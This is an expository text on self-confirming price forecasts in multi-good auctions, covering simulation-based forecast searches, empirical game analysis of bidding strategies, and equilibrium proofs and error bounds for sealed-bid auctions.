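This auction has no market-clearing prices. If the bidder that needs the pair gets it, the two prices total at most 30, so at least one good costs 15 or less and the other bidder wants it too. If the bidder that needs the pair gets nothing, at least one good goes unsold, and its price must be 0. The other bidder won't pay for a good when one is free, so both prices must be 0. But at those prices, the bidder that needs the pair wants to buy it.

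The rest of the proof shows that a self-confirming forecast would produce market-clearing prices:

1. Assume that the bidders' values are fixed, that the auctioneer breaks ties by a fixed rule, and that bidders with the same forecast always bid in the same way. The auction then always closes at the same prices, so a self-confirming distribution must give those prices a probability of 1.
2. Each bidder goes after the bundle that is best for it at the forecast prices. Since the forecast is correct, it gets that bundle.
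3. Every bidder therefore has its preferred bundle at the closing prices. Those prices clear the market, which contradicts the fact that no such prices exist.

The argument would fail if bidders could act at random, because the same forecast could then lead to different prices. In the earlier auction, bidder 1 values either good at 12 and bidder 2 values the pair at 20. At a forecast of 10 for each good, bidder 2 expects no gain or loss from entering. If it entered with a probability of 38/43 (about 88%) and bidder 1 tossed a coin to decide which good to favour, the closing prices would average exactly 10 each, confirming the forecast. The price-prediction rule doesn't allow this, because it always chooses the smaller bundle in a tie. Random entry would also be a bad policy for bidder 2, which would lose 2 or 3 every time it entered.

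### How uncertain values can help

Bidders rarely know exactly what the goods are worth to their rivals. That uncertainty can smooth the forecast map in the same way that differences in voters' switching points do.

With fixed values of 12 and 20, the average closing total drops from 22.5 to 1 as soon as the forecast total reaches 20. Suppose instead that the pair is worth between 13 and 23 to bidder 2, with every value in that range equally likely. Bidder 2 enters if its value is above the forecast total T, so each increase of 1 in T reduces the chance of entry by ten percentage points. For T between 13 and 23:

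average closing total = 1 + 21.5 × (23 − T) / 10

The two sides are equal when T is about 16, and bidder 2 then enters about 70% of the time. If bidder 1 again tosses a coin to decide which good to favour, a forecast of about 8 for each good is self-confirming. No individual auction has market-clearing prices, and none closes at a total of 16, because the total is 1 if bidder 2 stays out and 22 or 23 if it competes.

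Wellman and colleagues tested the idea on larger auctions, in which one bidder wanted any single good and each of the others needed the whole set. The set was always worth more to each of these other bidders than a single good was to the first bidder, but less than the first bidder's value for a single good multiplied by the number of goods. Under this condition, no market-clearing prices exist. They drew values of up to 50 at random and simulated a million auctions for each forecast they tried.

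They found forecasts of expected prices that were very nearly self-confirming with two bidders and two goods, five bidders and two goods, and five bidders and five goods. In the fourth case, with two bidders and five goods, the forecast prices kept shifting, but only by up to 0.25.

Forecasts with separate distributions behaved differently. The search did not settle on a forecast with two goods, but with five goods it immediately settled on one in which the first good would close at a price of 1 and the others at 0, whether there were two bidders or five. The bidders that needed all five goods did not bid, although the set appeared to cost almost nothing.

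The bidders stayed out because the simulation put the expected cost of the set at about 103, while the set was worth at most 50. Four of the goods had only ever closed at 0, but a bidder has to pay at least 1 to win a good with no bids. Because those higher prices had never occurred, the simulation treated every price from 1 to 50 as equally likely, for an average of 25.5 per good. With these bidders absent, the prices stayed at 1 and 0 and the forecast was correct. The non-existence proof does not cover this case because it assumes that bidders bid for the best bundle at the forecast prices.

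Wellman and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that nearly self-confirming distributions exist for a large class of auctions with varied values. If values and bids are whole numbers, uncertainty replaces one large jump in the forecast map with many small ones. An exact solution may still not exist, because a small jump can skip the point where the forecast would match the outcome.

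## Computing a self-confirming price forecast by simulation

The existence proofs give no method for finding a self-confirming forecast, and nobody can write down the forecast map for an auction of realistic size. But a computer can evaluate the map at any given forecast by simulating many auctions in which every bidder uses that forecast and recording the closing prices. The task is then to search for a forecast that the simulated auctions reproduce.

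### Simulate, replace and repeat

Wellman and colleagues use a simple search in which the results of one batch of simulations become the forecast for the next:

1. Choose a starting forecast, such as a price of zero for every good.
2. Draw values for all the bidders at random and simulate an auction in which every bidder uses the forecast. Repeat this many times.
3. Record the closing prices.
4. If they match the forecast closely enough, stop. Otherwise, make them the new forecast and return to step 2.

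The new forecast is the average closing price of each good when forecasting expected prices, or the share of simulated auctions in which each good closed at each price when forecasting separate distributions. A single pass from a starting forecast of zero gives the forecast described earlier, which is based on simulated straightforward bidding. The search then simulates bidders acting on that forecast, and then on the one after it.

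A match in step 4 means that the forecast is approximately self-confirming. Random sampling rules out an exact match.

Distribution forecasts need one extra step, because a bidder may face a price higher than any in the simulations and the bidding rule still needs probabilities for such prices. Wellman and colleagues therefore add a tiny, equal probability to every price above those observed. These added probabilities deterred bidders in the earlier five-good example.

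### Measuring the gap between two distributions

To decide whether two distributions match, Wellman and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Write F(x) for the forecast probability that a good closes at a price of x or less, and G(x) for the share of simulated auctions in which it did. The distance is the largest gap between the two at any price:

distance = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

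Take the forecast used earlier for a good with four possible closing prices, and suppose that the simulations give slightly different results.

| Closing price x | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of x or less | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Simulated share at x or less | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |

The distance is 0.15. With several goods, the procedure calculates a distance for each and uses the largest. It stops when that distance falls below a threshold, which Wellman and colleagues set at 0.01, or one percentage point.

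This is a strict test. If prices cannot exceed 50, a distance of 0.01 means that the forecast and simulated average prices of a good differ by at most 0.5. The test also requires a great many simulations. Two batches of 1,000 auctions drawn from the same distribution would typically be 0.03 or 0.04 apart by chance, so the procedure might never stop. With a million auctions in each batch, they would typically be only about 0.001 apart. However, the test compares the prices of each good separately, so it does not detect whether the prices of different goods rise and fall together.

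The user must also set a maximum number of passes, in case the distance never falls below the threshold. If the procedure reaches that maximum, it returns the average of the last few distributions, which is called smoothing.

### How often the procedure succeeds

Wellman and colleagues tried the procedure mainly on scheduling auctions like the one described earlier. With five bidders and five slots, they started from the prices that straightforward bidding produces and simulated a million auctions per pass. The distance fell to 0.007 after six passes.

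Osepayshvili and Wellman report average prices of 10.8, 6.5, 4.1, 2.3 and 1.0 for the five slots in the resulting forecast. Early slots cost more because they let a job finish sooner. Prices vary widely from one auction to the next, with a standard deviation of 7.7 for the first slot. The five prices total 24.7 on average, compared with 39.6 when everyone bids straightforwardly.

Wellman and colleagues then ran the procedure on 26 more auctions. Twenty-one were variants of the scheduling problem, with three to nine bidders and three to seven slots. Job lengths were either all equally likely or weighted towards short jobs, with half the jobs needing a single slot. The other five were the difficult auctions described earlier, in which no market-clearing prices exist.

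| Type of auction | Number tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, all job lengths equally likely | 10 | Distance below 0.01 within 11 passes |
| Scheduling, mostly short jobs | 11 | Distance below 0.01 within 7 passes |
| Five goods, random values, no market-clearing prices | 2 | Settled immediately |
| Two goods, random values, no market-clearing prices | 2 | Kept fluctuating, by up to 30% |
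| Two goods, fixed values, no market-clearing prices | 1 | Cycled until the limit of 100 passes |

The 21 successes are encouraging, but they all come from one family of problems, in which random job lengths and values smooth out the forecast map. The immediate successes with five goods are little evidence about the procedure, because they depended on the odd forecast that kept most bidders away.

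The searches for expected prices described earlier did better on the four difficult auctions with random values. Three settled, all within ten passes.

### When the forecasts go round in circles

As explained earlier, the auction with fixed values has no self-confirming forecast, so the procedure could not find one. After a few passes, it cycled among a small number of distributions. It stopped at the limit of 100 passes and returned the average of the last ten distributions. Osepayshvili and Wellman call this forecast "quite inaccurate", and bidders who relied on it generally lost money, although they could have avoided any loss by not bidding.

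Smoothing doesn't help in such a case. In the earlier auction, bidder 1 values either good at 12 and bidder 2 values the pair at 20. The price forecasts for goods 1 and 2 alternate between (11.5, 11) and (0, 1), so their average over one cycle is (5.75, 6), a total of 11.75. If the bidders act on that average, bidder 2 competes and the prices total 22.5.

The procedure can cycle even when a self-confirming forecast exists, as with the election forecasts. In the earlier version of this auction with uncertain values, the pair is worth between 13 and 23 to bidder 2, and a forecast total of about 16 confirms itself. A search that starts from zero never reaches it. Bidder 2 always enters at a forecast of zero, so the average total is 22.5. At a forecast of 22.5, bidder 2 almost never enters, and the average falls to about 2.1. At 2.1, bidder 2 always enters again. Even a search that starts near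 16 moves away, because each pass more than doubles the error and reverses its direction.

When the forecasts in a search over expected prices fluctuated, Wellman and colleagues restarted the search from the average of those prices, and it often converged immediately.

### Moving only part of the way

Pacaud, Coupechoux and Bechler (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Bidding Strategy for Simultaneous Ascending Auctions*, build averaging into every step of the search. They worked with a simplified auction in which bidders take turns, and Pacaud and colleagues later extended the method to simultaneous bids. Write p(t) for the forecast at step t and, as before, f(p) for the average closing prices that a forecast p produces. The search starts from zero prices and follows the rule

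p(t+1) = p(t) + [f(p(t)) − p(t)] / (t+1)

The first step moves the forecast all the way to the simulated prices, the second moves it half of the way, the third moves it a third of the way, and so on. Each forecast is then the plain average of all the simulated prices so far. Bidders' forecasts would follow the same path if they met repeatedly in the same auction and always forecast the average of past closing prices.

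In the example with uncertain values, averaging solves the problem. The forecast totals are 22.5, 12.3, 15.7, 15.9 and 16.0, and then stay close to 16.

The version with fixed values of 12 and 20 is harder because it has no self-confirming forecast. Pacaud and colleagues' forecast map for this auction has four cases, depending on whether bidder 2 competes and which good bidder 1 tries first.

| | Forecast for good 1 is the lower one, or equal | Forecast for good 1 is the higher one |
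|---|---|---|
| Forecast total below 20 | (11.5, 11) | (11, 11.5) |
| Forecast total of 20 or more | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Applying the averaging rule for ten steps gives these forecasts:

| Step t | Forecast p(t) | Forecast total | Bidder 2 | Average closing prices f(p(t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | competes | (11.5, 11) |
| 1 | (11.5, 11) | 22.5 | stays out | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (5.75, 6) | 11.75 | competes | (11.5, 11) |
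| 3 | (7.67, 7.67) | 15.33 | competes | (11.5, 11) |
| 4 | (8.63, 8.5) | 17.13 | competes | (11, 11.5) |
| 5 | (9.1, 9.1) | 18.2 | competes | (11.5, 11) |
| 6 | (9.5, 9.42) | 18.92 | competes | (11, 11.5) |
| 7 | (9.71, 9.71) | 19.43 | competes | (11.5, 11) |
| 8 | (9.94, 9.88) | 19.81 | competes | (11, 11.5) |
| 9 | (10.06, 10.06) | 20.11 | stays out | (1, 0) |
| 10 | (9.15, 9.05) | 18.2 | competes | (11, 11.5) |

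The forecast total rises as long as bidder 2 competes. At step 9 it passes 20, so bidder 2 stays out, and the low closing prices lower the next forecast total by 1.9. The total next passes 20 at step 18, but then falls by only 1.0, because each new result has less weight in the average. The difference between the two goods' forecasts also shrinks, because the good with the lower forecast always closes at the higher average price.

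The forecasts therefore converge to (10, 10). Pacaud and colleagues show that each price lies between 10 − 10/t and 10 + 1.75/t from the first step on. After 100 steps both are within 0.1 of 10, and after 1,000 steps within 0.01. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes ten times as many steps.

### What the limit means

The limit, (10, 10), is not self-confirming, because bidder 2 stays out at that forecast and the auction closes at (1, 0). If both forecast prices are 0.01 lower, bidder 2 competes and the average closing prices are (11.5, 11).

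Pacaud, Coupechoux and Bechler state that a limit of this sequence must be either a self-confirming forecast or a point where the forecast map jumps because at least one bidder changes its behaviour. Each forecast is an average of past results. If the map has no jump at the limit, forecasts close to the limit produce prices close to those that the limit itself produces. The average of these prices must approach the same values, so the limit equals the prices it produces and is therefore self-confirming.

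In the example, the jump is where bidder 2 switches between entering and staying out. The search stays near that point, and in the long run bidder 2 competes in 38 of every 43 steps, or about 88%. If bidder 2 entered at random with that probability, a forecast of 10 for each good would be correct on average. The search therefore reproduces the entry rate of a randomizing bidder, although bidder 2 does not randomize at any single forecast.

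A forecaster can tell which kind of limit the search has reached by simulating auctions at the limit and just to either side of it. Checking that successive forecasts agree, as in the procedure of Wellman and colleagues, is not enough, because averaging keeps shrinking the steps until successive forecasts agree, however wrong they are. After 1,000 steps in the example, the forecast changes by at most about 0.01 per good from one step to the next, but the forecast total is still wrong by about 2.5 when bidder 2 competes and by about 19 when it stays out.

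A limit at a jump still gives some information, because it marks prices at which a bidder's decision is finely balanced. Pacaud and colleagues note that forecasts above the limit generally deter bidders, while forecasts below it lead to high closing prices. Here the total of 20 is bidder 2's value for the pair, and the even split reflects bidder 1's readiness to switch between the goods. In a larger auction, the limit alone would not reveal whose decision was finely balanced, but comparing simulated bids on either side of it could.

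No auction in the example closes at a total of 20, so the limit is not the price a bidder should expect to pay. The limit also doesn't determine whether bidder 2 should enter. If bidder 2 stopped the search at step 9, it would stay out and lose nothing, but if it ran one more step, it would enter and lose 2 or 3. In their tree search, Pacaud and colleagues avoid relying on one exact figure by randomly shifting each simulated bidder's forecast by up to one bid increment.

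The method still has advantages over the alternatives. The averaged forecast comes from simulated auctions, so it reflects the bid increment and other auction rules, which do not affect the usual calculation of market-clearing prices. It also takes little computation. For auctions with four bidders and eleven goods, the calculation usually took a few minutes and needed to be done only once, before the auction.

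Uncertain values complicate this method. Wellman and colleagues draw new values in every simulated auction and search for one forecast that is right on average. Pacaud and colleagues calculate a separate limit for each possible combination of bidders' values. In one version of their tree search, they average these limits to choose which bids to examine first. The two approaches can give different answers. For example, if the pair is worth between 13 and 23 to bidder 2, the limit for each value is a total roughly equal to that value, so the limits average about 18. But if both bidders acted on a forecast total of 18, the average closing total would be 11.75. The self-confirming total is 16.

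### Does averaging always settle?

Pacaud and colleagues conjecture that the averaged forecasts converge in every simultaneous ascending auction in which the bidders know each other's values. The forecasts converged in every auction they tried, and they report that convergence was about as fast in larger auctions as in the two-good example. Coupechoux (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Simultaneous Ascending Auctions*, states without proof that the forecasts always converge with two bidders and two complementary goods.

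Shrinking the steps does not by itself prove that the forecast always settles. The fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to more than any fixed number, so the forecast can still move any distance given enough steps. This helps the search recover from a bad start, but it also means that a forecast of several prices could in principle keep circling, ever more slowly, without settling. A proof would have to show that the way bidders respond to forecasts rules this out, and few auctions are small enough for anyone to write down the map from forecasts to prices and check.

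Pacaud and colleagues left the general proof for future work. Their 2025 journal article on uncertain values builds on the same sequence, and the conjecture still appears to be open.

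## How bidders with self-confirming forecasts fared in ascending auctions

A self-confirming forecast is accurate if everyone uses it, but a bidder also needs to know whether using it is profitable. Researchers cannot work this out analytically for a realistic ascending auction, so they have simulated auctions between bidders with different strategies and compared the bidders' earnings.

### Looking for equilibria by simulation

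When a game is too complex to solve, empirical game analysis replaces it with a much smaller one. The researcher chooses a set of candidate strategies, simulates the game many times for each combination, and records each strategy's average payoff. The resulting table defines a game in which a player's only decision is which candidate to use. The researcher then looks for Nash equilibria of that smaller game.

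*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives an example with three bidders and three goods, sold one after another in first-price sealed-bid auctions. Each bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount, either 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The table gives a bidder's average payoff when its two rivals both use the same fraction.

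| Bidder's own fraction | Rivals use 0.3 | Rivals use 0.5 | Rivals use 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| 0.5 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| 0.7 | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

If all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5, and a bidder that switched alone would earn only 44.2 or 28.9, so all three using 0.3 is an equilibrium among these candidates. If all three use 0.7, a bidder could gain 7.9 by switching alone to 0.5. The most any one bidder could gain by switching alone measures how far a combination is from equilibrium.

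The equilibrium still holds when 0.4 is added as a fourth candidate, because a bidder that switched to it would earn 50.5. But 0.3 is the lowest fraction in the set, so the table doesn't show whether a bidder would do better with 0.2.

### Fifty-three strategies for five time slots

Wellman and colleagues used this method in 2008 to test self-confirming forecasts in the scheduling auction with five bidders and five time slots. They focused mainly on the strategy that bids using the self-confirming forecast with a separate probability distribution for each slot (the "self-confirming strategy" below). They compared it with 52 other strategies, which *Generating Trading Agent Strategies* (Reeves, 2005) lists in full.

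| Type of strategy | Number | What varies within the type |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward bidding | 1 | Nothing |
| Straightforward bidding with an allowance for sunk costs | 20 | How much of a held good's price the bidder still counts, from none to 95% |
| Forecasts of a single price per slot | 13 | The source of the forecast, such as past prices or market-clearing prices |
| Forecasts with probabilities | 19 | The source and shape of the distribution |

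A bidder using the most cautious candidate strategy forecasts infinite prices. It bids only when its job needs a single slot, so it never risks paying for only part of a bundle.

Five bidders can choose from 53 strategies in 4,187,106 combinations, ignoring which bidder uses which strategy. Wellman and colleagues simulated 4,457 of these combinations, or about 0.1%, running an average of seven million auctions for each. These were enough to test whether all five bidders using the same strategy is an equilibrium, because that test needs only the combination in which all five use it and the 52 in which one bidder switches to another strategy.

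When all five bidders used the self-confirming strategy, each earned 4.51 on average, and none of the 52 possible switches would have earned a bidder more, so universal use of the strategy is an equilibrium among the candidates. Bidders earned only 1.35 in the same auction when they all bid straightforwardly. They earned 5.80 when they all shared the overestimate based on average market-clearing prices, but sharing that overestimate was not an equilibrium.

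Wellman and colleagues also calculated how much a bidder could gain by switching from each of the other combinations they had simulated. These figures are minimums because the team had not simulated every possible switch.

| Strategies of the five bidders | Gain available from switching |
|---|---|
| All use the self-confirming strategy | 0 |
| Four use it, and one uses the distribution of prices from simulated straightforward bidding | More than 0.13 |
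| Three use it, and two use that other distribution | More than 0.19 |
| Any other combination simulated | More than 0.25 |

A gain of 0.13 is about 3% of the average payoff of 4.51, and a gain of 0.25 is about 6%. None of the other simulated combinations is an equilibrium, and the two closest to equilibrium consist mostly of bidders using the self-confirming strategy.

The other four million combinations could include further equilibria. To narrow the possibilities, Wellman and colleagues examined eight groups of strategies that included the self-confirming one. They had simulated every combination within each group, and could not enlarge any group with the available data. In each group, they discarded any strategy that did worse than another regardless of what rivals chose, then repeated this with the remaining strategies. Only the self-confirming strategy was left, so none of the groups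 has another equilibrium, even among those in which bidders choose between strategies at random.

However, the groups of strategies were small. In the version of the experiment that Reeves describes, with 4,916 combinations, the largest group had ten strategies and the others had five or fewer. In three of the groups, the self-confirming strategy was the best choice whatever the other bidders did. This is the most direct evidence that it can also do well against rivals that use a different strategy, which an equilibrium does not guarantee.

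Wellman and colleagues had complete data for 49 of the 1,326 pairs of strategies that exclude the self-confirming one. If all five bidders chose randomly between the two strategies in any of these 49 pairs, each using the same probabilities as the others, a bidder could gain at least 0.32 by switching to another strategy.

### Accuracy is not enough

An earlier experiment on the same auction suggests that the strategy's success depends on more than accuracy. MacKie-Mason and colleagues tested a self-confirming forecast that gave a single expected price for each slot. When the only alternative was straightforward bidding, using the forecast was better whatever the other bidders did, and bidders earned 3.05 each when they all used it.

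They then added three more forecasts, and universal use of the self-confirming prices was no longer an equilibrium. If every bidder used those prices, which were right on average, a bidder could gain by switching to a less accurate forecast. In the equilibrium they found, each bidder uses the self-confirming prices with 45% probability and the prices that clear average demand with 55% probability.

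MacKie-Mason and colleagues explain that results depend on how a bidder uses a forecast as well as on how good it is. The self-confirming prices for the five slots total 31.3, while the prices that clear average demand total 42. A higher forecast makes a bidder more cautious, which probably helps because the rule for bidding with single-price forecasts leaves out how far actual prices may exceed their average. A forecast with probabilities includes that risk, so a bidder has less need to exaggerate prices.

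### Sixteen other scheduling auctions

Wellman and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the analysis in 16 other auctions, with three to eight bidders and three to seven slots, to see whether the result was specific to one auction. In half of them all job lengths were equally likely, and in the other half most jobs were short. They calculated a new self-confirming forecast for each auction.

Osepayshvili and Wellman report how much, as a percentage of the average payoff, a bidder could gain by abandoning the self-confirming strategy while all the others kept using it. The table includes the main experiment for comparison.

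| Job lengths | Slots | 3 bidders | 5 bidders | 6 bidders | 8 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 3 | 1.24% | 0 | – | 0.56% |
| All equally likely | 5 | 1.35% | 0 (main experiment) | – | 1.59% |
| All equally likely | 7 | 0.81% | – | 0.52% | 4.98% |
| Mostly short | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.83% |
| Mostly short | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.60% |
| Mostly short | 7 | 0 | – | 0.04% | – |

In 15 of the 16 auctions, a bidder could gain less than 2% by switching strategies. The exception had eight bidders and seven slots, where switching could add 0.133 to an average payoff of 2.67, or about 5%. In six auctions no switch raised the bidder's payoff, although sampling error leaves some doubt about three of these. In the most doubtful case, Wellman and colleagues estimated the probability of an exact equilibrium among the candidates at 60%.

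These tests were also easier to pass than the main one because bidders had fewer strategies to switch to. In 11 of the auctions, a bidder had 26 alternatives instead of 52. In the other five, all with mostly short jobs, it had only six, which the researchers chose because they had done well elsewhere. Having so few alternatives may partly explain the low figures for short jobs.

For the 11 auctions with six or fewer bidders, Wellman and colleagues also looked for an equilibrium in which all bidders choose their strategies at random with the same probabilities. They used a procedure modelled on evolution, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In the equilibria they found, bidders used the self-confirming strategy at least 55% of the time, even in auctions where universal use of it was not quite an equilibrium. In eight of the auctions, they used it more than 90%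 of the time.

### When the forecast does not confirm itself

The strategy did badly in the auction with fixed values and no self-confirming forecast, where one bidder values either good at 20 and the other values the pair at 30. Bidders who relied on the averaged forecast there generally lost money.

Wellman and colleagues found this whichever of the 53 candidate strategies the rival used, but those tests differ less than they might seem to. The bidder that needs both goods faces a rival that wants only one, and such a rival bids straightforwardly under every candidate strategy. To win both goods, the bidder would have to pay about 40 for a pair worth 30.

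A bidder can detect this problem before the auction starts, because the search has already failed by then. Wellman and colleagues list a better response to such failures as one of the improvements their strategy still needs.

The comparison does not show how much uncertainty about values is needed for the strategy to work. The auction differs from the scheduling auctions both in having fixed values and in how the bidders' wants conflict. Auctions with the same conflict but random values would help separate the effects of these two differences. Wellman and colleagues searched for forecasts in four such auctions, as described earlier, but did not test how well bidders did using them.

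### From the candidates to the whole game

The simulations provide better evidence against an equilibrium than for one. If a bidder gains by switching from the self-confirming strategy to another candidate, it could make the same switch in the full auction, so every bidder using the self-confirming strategy is not an exact equilibrium there either. Bidders gained by switching in nine of the 16 additional auctions, by amounts too large to be sampling error. Finding no gain among the candidates would not establish an equilibrium, because a bidder might still gain from a strategy outside the set.

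The set leaves out a great many strategies. With five slots and prices from 0 to 50, there are about 345 million possible combinations of current prices alone. A complete strategy must specify which of the 32 possible sets of slots to bid on at each combination, and that choice may also depend on which slots the bidder holds. Reeves cites a result by Olivier Armantier and colleagues that equilibria among candidates approach an equilibrium of the full game as the candidates come to cover all possible strategies, but 53 strategies are far from covering them all.

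A new strategy is easy to test against the existing equilibrium, since this takes only one more combination, with four bidders using the self-confirming strategy and one using the new strategy. The tree search by Pacaud and colleagues is one such new strategy, although they compared it with price-prediction bidding in different auctions.

All 53 candidates also decide what to bid using only the current prices and the goods they hold, whereas real bidders may take earlier rounds into account. A bidder that remembered those rounds might notice that a rival always returned to the same two slots and infer that it needed both, which might make it profitable to abandon the self-confirming strategy. It could also punish a rival for bidding on its slots, and the threat of punishment could support other equilibria in which prices stay low. Wellman and colleagues call the exclusion of strategies that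 use this history a substantive limitation, which they accepted to keep the problem manageable.

The scheduling problem is a special case too. Each bidder needs a fixed number of slots, gains nothing from extra ones, and never prefers a later finish to an earlier one. The main danger is therefore paying for an incomplete set of slots, and a price forecast is well suited to preventing that. When bidders want several identical goods, the main concern is how their own bids affect prices, and there a simpler strategy beat one based on self-confirming forecasts. The simulated auctions also had no budgets or limits on late activity, both of which can matter in spectrum sales.

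Finally, the bidders had unusually good information. They did not know each other's values, but the researchers calculated the self-confirming forecast from the same probabilities used to draw those values. A real bidder has to estimate the probabilities, and rivals with different estimates would make different forecasts. The experiments do not measure how quickly the strategy's advantage shrinks as those estimates get worse.

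## Sealed-bid auctions, where a self-confirming forecast can give an equilibrium

In an ascending auction, simulations can test a self-confirming forecast only against a list of alternative strategies. For simultaneous one-shot sealed-bid auctions, Wellman and colleagues (2012) proved that if bidders' values are independent, a set of strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium exactly when each bidder responds optimally to a correct forecast of the highest rival bids. Theorists had previously worked out equilibria only for special cases, such as auctions where some bidders want one particular good and the rest want several.

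### Why bidders should forecast rival bids

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so that bid is the closing price. For a losing bidder, the highest rival bid and the closing price differ. Suppose the goods from the earlier auction, in which bidder 1 values either good at 12 and bidder 2 values the pair at 20, are sold in two second-price sealed-bid auctions with the following bids.

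| | Good 1 | Good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's bid | 12 | 0 |
| Bidder 2's bid | 13 | 13 |
| Closing price | 12 | 0 |
| Highest rival bid for bidder 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Highest rival bid for bidder 2 | 12 | 0 |

Bidder 2 wins the pair for 12 and gains 8. If bidder 1 relied on closing prices, it would expect to get good 2 for nothing but would have to beat a bid of 13. Good 2 closed at 0 only because bidder 1 did not bid on it. The highest rival bid leaves out the bidder's own bid, so it stays the same whatever the bidder does.

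These bids are an equilibrium because bidder 2 needs both goods and cannot get them for less than 12, while bidder 1 would have to pay 13 for a good worth 12. In the ascending format, the same two bidders had no self-confirming forecast, because bidder 1 could switch to good 2 after losing good 1. With sealed bids, bidder 1 doesn't learn that it has lost good 1 until the auction is over.

Forecasts of closing prices also differ from the average rival bid in a predictable direction. Suppose two bidders compete for one good, and each is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100. The average rival bid is 50. In a second-price auction the closing price is the lower of the two bids, which averages about 33. In a first-price auction it is the higher bid, which averages about 67.

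### The proof

Wellman and colleagues assume independent private values. Each bidder knows its own values, everyone knows the probabilities of the other bidders' values, and one bidder's values carry no information about another's. A forecast gives a probability for every combination of highest rival bids. An optimal bidder chooses the bids that earn the largest average surplus under its forecast.

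1. Take the rivals' strategies as given. Rivals cannot see the bidder's bids before they submit their own, so the bidder cannot influence what they bid.
2. Because values are independent, the probabilities of the rivals' bids are the same whatever the bidder's own values are. Rival bids also reveal nothing about what the goods are worth to the bidder.
3. What the bidder wins and pays depends only on its own bids and the highest rival bid for each good. The probabilities of those highest bids are therefore all it needs to calculate the average surplus from any bids it might make.
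4. The bidder's best response to its rivals is therefore the optimal response to a correct forecast of the highest rival bids.
5. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every bidder plays a best response to the others. Strategies are therefore an equilibrium if every bidder responds optimally to a correct forecast, and in any equilibrium every bidder does so.

A bidder with several equally good responses may choose among them at random. When all bidders' values follow the same probability distribution and all bidders use the same strategy, each faces the same distribution of rival bids, so one self-confirming forecast works for all of them. But in the two-good example, each bidder needs its own forecast.

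The theorem also covers first-price auctions, because the winner pays its own bid. The third step has a small gap when bids tie. A bidder's chance of winning is one-half if it ties with one rival and one-third if it ties with two, but the highest rival bid alone isn't enough to determine how many rivals made it. Ties are rare if bidders can bid any amount.

The theorem describes what an equilibrium looks like but does not guarantee that one exists. In *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity*, Cai and Papadimitriou (2014) know of no existence proof for simultaneous second-price auctions. A bidder's surplus can jump when its bid passes a rival's, so the usual proofs, which rely on continuity, do not apply. If bidders can choose only from a finite list of bids, an equilibrium does exist, though bidders may have to choose their bids at random, and it is not clear how close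 it comes to an equilibrium of the original auction. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) describes existence as an open question in general for auctions with continuous values and bids.

### Where the proof breaks down

The first step fails in an ascending auction, because rivals see a bidder's early bids and can respond to them. In the ascending version of the two-good auction, the prices total 1 if bidder 2 stays out and 22 or 23 if it competes, so no single distribution of prices is correct in both cases. Bidder 2 could find its best response if it knew how bidder 1 would react to every bid, but that requires much more information than a price forecast provides. In their 2008 article, Wellman and colleagues therefore describe bidding on self-confirming forecasts in ascending auctions as "provably not optimal in general".

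If bidders' values are correlated, the second step fails even with sealed bids. Suppose each bidder knows its own values, but an industry boom raises everyone's. A bidder with high values should then expect its rivals to bid high too, so it needs a different forecast for each set of values it might have.

A more serious problem arises when rivals know something about what the good is worth to the bidder. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) gives the example of an antiques expert, whose valuation is evidence of whether a piece is authentic. Suppose a desk is equally likely to be genuine and worth 100 or a reproduction worth 10, and the expert bids exactly what it is worth. A second bidder cannot tell the difference, values the desk at 55 on average, and correctly forecasts a rival bid of either 10 or 100. If the second bidder bids 55, it wins only reproductions, pays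 10 for each and gains nothing, even though its forecast and average valuation suggest an even chance of gaining 45.

Values can be correlated without causing this problem. Suppose several companies are bidding for a building plot, and an uncertain future tax would reduce its value to all of them. Each company has private information only about how well the plot suits its own business. A company then can't learn anything about the tax from a rival's bid. Wellman, Hong and Page prove that the companies can bid as if their values were independent in this case.

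### How much forecast errors matter

Real forecasts are never exactly right, so Wellman and colleagues (2012) calculate how far errors can take bidders from equilibrium. They measure the errors in two ways.

The first, δ(KS), is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance used earlier, applied to all the goods together. It is the largest difference, over all sets of price levels with one level per good, between the forecast and true probabilities that the highest rival bid on every good is at or below that good's level.

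The second is the bundle probability distance, δ(BP). For a given set of bids, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast and true probabilities of winning each possible bundle. For example, the distance is above zero if a bidder has an even chance of winning each of two goods and treats the two outcomes as independent when they usually go together.

| Bundle won | Neither | Good 1 only | Good 2 only | Both |
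|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True probability | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Gap | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The gaps add up to 0.60, so the distance is 0.30, even though the forecast is exactly right about the chance of winning each good.

Write V for the highest value any bundle can have and B for the maximum payment, which is the largest possible total of one bidder's bids. If every bidder responds optimally to its forecast, the most that any of them can gain on average by changing strategy is

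2 × δ(BP) × V + 4 × δ(KS) × B

With a maximum value of 100, a maximum payment of 80 and both errors at 0.01, this comes to 2 + 3.2 = 5.2.

The bound combines two kinds of mistake. An error of 0.01 in the bundle probabilities can make a bidder overestimate the average value of what it will win by at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. An error of 0.01 in the price distribution can make it underestimate its average payment by at most 2 × 0.01 × 80 = 1.6. The bidder can therefore overrate the bids it chooses by up to 2.6 and underrate a better set by up to 2.6, so it may miss an improvement of up to 5.2.

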